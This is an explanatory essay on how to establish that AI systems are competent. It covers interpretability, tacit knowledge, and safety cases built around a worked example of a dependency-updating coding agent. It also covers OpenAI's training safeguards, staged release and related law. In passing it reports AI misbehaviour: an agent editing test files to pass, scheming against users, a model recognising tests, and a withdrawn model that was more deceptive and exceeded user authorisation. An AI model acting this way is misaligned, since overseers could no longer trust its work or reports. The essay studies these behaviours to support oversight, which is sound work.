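The most practical benefit for an examiner is in choosing tests. If a model adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its wrong answers should often be off by exactly ten. For example, a slightly low estimate would turn 95 into 85. The examiner can look for these errors, concentrating on the sums where they are most likely. An examiner who believed Claude's own account of how it adds would look for forgotten carries instead.

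Interpretability may also help show what a failure means. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined the internal features of several small models as they handled medical cases in different question formats. Features connected with the medical content changed much less between formats than randomly chosen features did. This suggests that the models processed the cases similarly in each format, and that the multiple-choice format interfered later, when they produced an answer. If so, a wrong multiple-choice answer wasn't good evidence that a model lacked medical knowledge. For one of the models, though, the result depended on how the researchers combined the measurements.

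These methods are still far from being able to certify an expense-claims agent. Lindsey and colleagues said their approach gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. A claim of competence covers thousands of cases, and the mechanism may differ from one answer to the next.

Another problem is that even a full description of a model's mechanism doesn't supply a standard that people can't state. We can tell that Claude's method of addition is sound because we know what addition is. If researchers traced exactly how a model decides that a patch is maintainable, someone would still have to judge whether those were good reasons. Interpretability could still expose a plainly bad reason, such as relying on the ink next to a mole.

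Liu and colleagues propose instead that AI systems write down their working knowledge as "Knowledge Objects", each with a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. Experts could then approve or correct them, and later users would see who had checked what. This might produce a useful specification that nobody had had time to write. But the addition example shows that an expert could approve a good rule that the model doesn't follow, so somebody would still have to compare the rule with the model's behaviour.

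### What a model can learn from text

In some respects, a model trained on writing can only have learned what people managed to write down. Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge show where this limit applies.

Models can often learn relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't. Liu and colleagues quote an estimate that organisations document only 5 to 20 percent of what they know, but much of the rest leaves traces in forum arguments, drafts and code reviews, which are also in training data. A model trained on a hundred rejected patches from one project may learn one of that project's unwritten rules. Models may be able to infer what Shaw calls implicit context, but they cannot learn about a smell from text if a chemical plant's operators never mention it.

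Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, so text is a poor source for it. A model can learn everything cyclists have written and still be unable to balance a bicycle. Héder points to robots that can ride, so this isn't a limit on machines in general.

Collective tacit knowledge is the disputed case. Collins holds that people get it by living in a society, which computers don't do. But his work shows how much of a community's knowledge someone can acquire through language alone. He spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a specialist answered questions in writing. Of nine researchers who tried to identify the specialist, seven weren't sure and two chose Collins. He calls the kind of expertise he gained *interactional expertise*. A language model's training resembles the way he learned more than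 it resembles an apprenticeship, although Collins learned from live conversation in which people could correct him.

Collective taste also seems partly learnable, since Spangher and colleagues' full model picked up some of what readers like from stories and votes. But a community's taste changes, and a model trained on last year's votes won't reflect the change unless somebody supplies newer votes. An examiner could therefore test Collins's view with cases in which the accepted answer has changed since the training data ended.

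#### Whether this counts as tacit knowledge

Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge separated people from computers. His followers disagree about what he should have said. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, regards the success of neural networks as strong support for Polanyi, because these networks learn from masses of clues instead of explicit rules. But he denies that machines are like us, since they have no living body through which to experience meaning.

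Héder argues that autonomous robots are tacit knowers, at least at the level of animals. He rejects Collins's claim that computers have only explicit knowledge. In his view, program code expresses the programmer's knowledge, and calling it the robot's knowledge is like saying that an insect follows explicit instructions because it has DNA.

Lowney's objection matters little when checking competence. If two systems do equally good work in every case, the one with experiences isn't more competent. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge matters more to examiners because it concerns how the work gets done. Davies proposed in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule's cases have a common cause inside the system. A table that stored every two-digit sum separately would give all the right answers without tacit knowledge of addition, because deleting one entry wouldn't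 affect the others. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this condition, but Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can.

Claude's addition seems to meet it in part. The model uses the same feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 in both 36 + 59 and 46 + 29. Lindsey and colleagues also found this feature at work in text that wasn't about arithmetic, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year from a journal's volume number. If one mechanism handles all such sums, passing a few of them is good evidence about the rest. Examiners can draw the same kind of inference from a human exam because of what they know about people. So far, researchers have found mechanisms like this for two-digit sums and some other simple tasks, but not for deciding whether a maintainer would want to keep a patch.

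## Combining proofs, tests and judgement in one argument

A company deciding whether to let a coding agent change its software without human review may have a proof about one small program, test results for a few hundred changes and the opinions of five maintainers. None of these is enough alone, so someone has to judge whether they are enough together, and other people need to be able to check that judgement.

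Safety engineers make such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and other industries adopted them later, and AI developers became seriously interested in 2024. The same structure works for a claim that a system is competent.

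### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case has four main parts:

- The *claim* states what is true of the system in the stated use, for example that fewer than 1 in 200 of an agent's changes will cause a serious failure.
- The *evidence* is the proofs, test results and verdicts.
- The *argument* gives the reasons why this evidence supports the claim.
- The *stated doubts*, which specialists call *defeaters*, are reasons why the claim might be false anyway, each with an answer or an admission that there isn't one.

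Writers of safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new types of cyberattack. If the evidence were a list of hacking tasks the system had failed, readers would still need a reason to think it would fail other tasks.

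Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a case for the claim, a case against it and an account of the remaining risk. They also look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but may be true enough for the decision, such as "next year's changes will resemble last year's".

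The claim in a safety case is much weaker than the claim in a proof. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It thought a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full one could be hundreds of pages long.

### Shaw's credentials

A long argument can easily lose track of how strong each piece of evidence is. Shaw's "credentials" keep this information attached. Each entry in a credential has an attribute, a value, a credibility (how far to trust the value) and a provenance (where the value came from). Her example concerns latency, the delay before a system responds:

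| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | At most 10 ms | 90% of the time | Requirement |
| Latency | A probability distribution | High | Prediction from a model |
| Latency | 8 ± 2 ms | High | Benchmark |
| Latency | 9 ± 5 ms | Low | Observed |
| Latency | Risky interactions | Medium | Human judgement |

An ordinary specification would contain only the requirement. The credential also records that the benchmark and the observations differ, and that someone is worried about interactions that both may have missed.

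It doesn't settle whether the system is fast enough. If "±" marks the outer limits, the benchmark meets the requirement. If it means one standard deviation of a bell curve, 84 percent of the benchmark's responses and 58 percent of the observed ones arrive within 10 milliseconds, both below the required 90 percent.

Shaw would also like a "field guide" that lists, for each way of checking software, which properties it covers, what it costs and how much confidence it gives. An engineer could use it to work out how much confidence a given budget allows, or what a required level of confidence will cost. Nobody has written this guide yet, and she leaves open how to choose the best combination of checks.

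### A coding agent that merges updates

Most software depends on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain. When a new version of a library is released, someone has to update the software to use it and fix whatever breaks. Suppose a company makes about 2,000 of these *dependency updates* a year and wants an agent to merge them without human review.

The company first has to state how it will use the agent. It decides that the agent may update 40 internal services for six months, but not the payment or login software. Its main claim is that fewer than 1 in 200 merges will cause a serious failure, and that staff can undo any such merge within 15 minutes. This claim depends on five smaller ones. The results in the table are invented, but they are the kind of numbers each check would give.

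| Claim | Check | Result | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can merge only what the rules allow | Proof about a gatekeeper, a small program that allows or blocks each merge | True for every request | Whether the rules are the right ones |
| Merged updates don't break the services | Test suites, checked with planted errors | The tests catch 80% of the errors | Behaviour that no test covers |
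| The agent handles the changes that a library's makers announce | Rubric, with a model judge that maintainers spot-check | 97% of criteria met | Changes that nobody announced |
| The agent's updates are as good as the staff's | Maintainers' blind verdicts on 100 updates from each | 82 of the agent's accepted, 85 of the staff's | Faults that all the maintainers miss |
| Serious failures are rare and staff can undo them | Trial of 600 merges, and 60 rehearsals of undoing one | No serious failures, and every rehearsal worked | Rare, slow or permanent harm |

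The proof is the strongest evidence, but it covers the least, because it applies only to the gatekeeper and not to the agent's judgement. Still, if the gatekeeper's rules forbid changes to test files, the agent can't pass the tests by editing them.

The blind verdicts make it unlikely that the agent is much worse than the staff, but they don't establish that it is as good. With only 100 updates from each source, the agent's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 13 percentage points below the staff's to 7 points above it.

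#### Putting the numbers together

The company might hope that whatever the tests miss, the agent will notice when it reads the new code. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 updates would break something, the tests miss 20 percent of these faults and the agent misses 50 percent. If the misses are independent, the number that get through is

$$30 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 3.$$

But if the agent overlooks everything the tests overlook, 6 get through. Some overlap is likely, since a fault that appears only after a week of running is hard to find with either method. The company should assume 6 until it has measured the overlap, which it could do by planting faults and counting how many get past both checks.

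The same problem affects the trial. With no serious failure in 600 merges, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.5 percent, which just meets its target of 1 in 200. The 60 successful rehearsals similarly suggest that attempts to undo a merge fail less than 5 percent of the time. Multiplying these limits gives

$$0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.00025,$$

or one merge in 4,000 that causes a serious failure and can't be undone. Each limit has its own 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the company can be only about 90 percent confident in both. The multiplication also assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. An update to the tool that installs new versions could break a service and also stop staff from restoring the old version. The company can add that tool to the agent's forbidden list, which is an improvement to the system that came from writing the argument.

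Doubts about the five claims add up. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the chances that each is false, then

$$P(\text{at least one is false}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5,$$

whether or not the errors are related. With a 2 percent chance for each claim, the total is at most 10 percent. If the company has a 20 percent doubt about whether it can undo a bad merge, more proofs about the gatekeeper won't make the whole case any stronger than that.

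#### A poisoned update

All five checks could miss the most worrying case, in which an attacker slips code that steals passwords into the new version of a popular library. The library still does everything it did before, so the tests pass. A maintainer who sees only a changed version number has no reason to refuse the update. A trial of 600 merges may not include such an attack, and undoing the merge doesn't recover the passwords.

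The company could keep passwords away from these services and wait a week before merging any update, hoping that someone else finds an attack first. These steps would probably reduce the risk, but the company won't have measured by how much, and waiting delays urgent security fixes. In an honest safety case, the company would list poisoned updates as an unresolved doubt and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the services.

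If the supplier replaces the model during the six months, the company will need new blind verdicts and a new trial, but the proof about the gatekeeper will still hold.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a similar case, in which a fictional robotics company uses a coding agent to write software for robots that work near people. They focused on the risk of *scheming*, in which an agent secretly works against the people using it. One difficulty was code in products the company had already shipped, because staff can quickly restore an old version on the company's own servers, but doing so on robots in customers' factories is much harder. They also note that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently provide to customers.

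### Safety cases and staged release at OpenAI

OpenAI now wants something similar for training its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

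According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and set limits on how often a model may recognise a test before work has to stop. The guidelines cover only this type of training, not use of the finished model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that the guidelines also call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks following the guidelines would be a great improvement, though not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would extend veto power to the board and technical staff, and count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Because serious failures are rare, counting blocked attempts would also provide earlier evidence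 that a model is getting worse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes introducing models in three stages. Models first run in isolated research environments without live internet access, then OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and finally customers get them. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The coding agent's limited trial follows the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because good behaviour under tight restrictions is only partial evidence of good behaviour under looser ones.

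Staged release therefore depends on noticing trouble and stopping it quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A newer system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. Most of the delay is in detecting a problem and deciding what to do about it. Help Net Security also gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

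OpenAI tested another set of safeguards by replaying a few situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is a sensible check, like keeping a test for every bug a project has fixed, but it covers only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

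### What the law asks for

Laws can require a result, a process or a document. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, mainly requires a result. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article also requires a document, since the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

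The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. But the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. Without a finished standard, a provider has to choose its own measure and threshold and defend them with an argument much like a safety case.

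Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits, which can show that a company did what it promised without showing that its promises were adequate. The value of a clean audit therefore depends on whether the auditors may question the company's standards and run their own tests.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written to cover this law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company will support state laws until Congress acts.

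### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a system. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

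In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He also concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident, so his review supports preparing safety cases carefully as well as distrusting them.

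Feakins and colleagues think AI developers make the problem worse by waiting until a model is ready for release to write the safety case. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout design, not because test planes don't crash. A safety case started early can still change the design, and the people writing it are under less pressure to approve a finished product.

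Independent review is the usual remedy, but it can fail too. The Nimrod project's independent adviser was the company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for not doing that job properly. Planted errors could also test such reviewers.

Another remedy is to record the evidence against the claim. Some AI researchers have proposed that a second team write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases. Assurance 2.0 instead puts the doubts in the same document as the argument, so readers can see which remain unanswered. This works only if the authors look for serious doubts and the decision-maker reads them.

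Barrett and colleagues would therefore test whether the person approving a system can explain the case, reason from it, predict what will happen, challenge the case and revise it. Before the trial, the manager in charge of the coding agent could predict how many merges staff will have to undo and which services will cause the most trouble. A manager whose predictions are badly wrong probably doesn't understand the agent well enough to approve it.

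There is some evidence that these methods affect decisions. Barrett and colleagues found that writing their case changed the design of the fictional company's system, but they were testing their own method, and nobody has yet taken the tests for decision-makers. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a review can reach an unwelcome conclusion. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The decision shows the value of testing and acting on the results, but OpenAI might have made it without a safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows its leaders to reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees these decisions.
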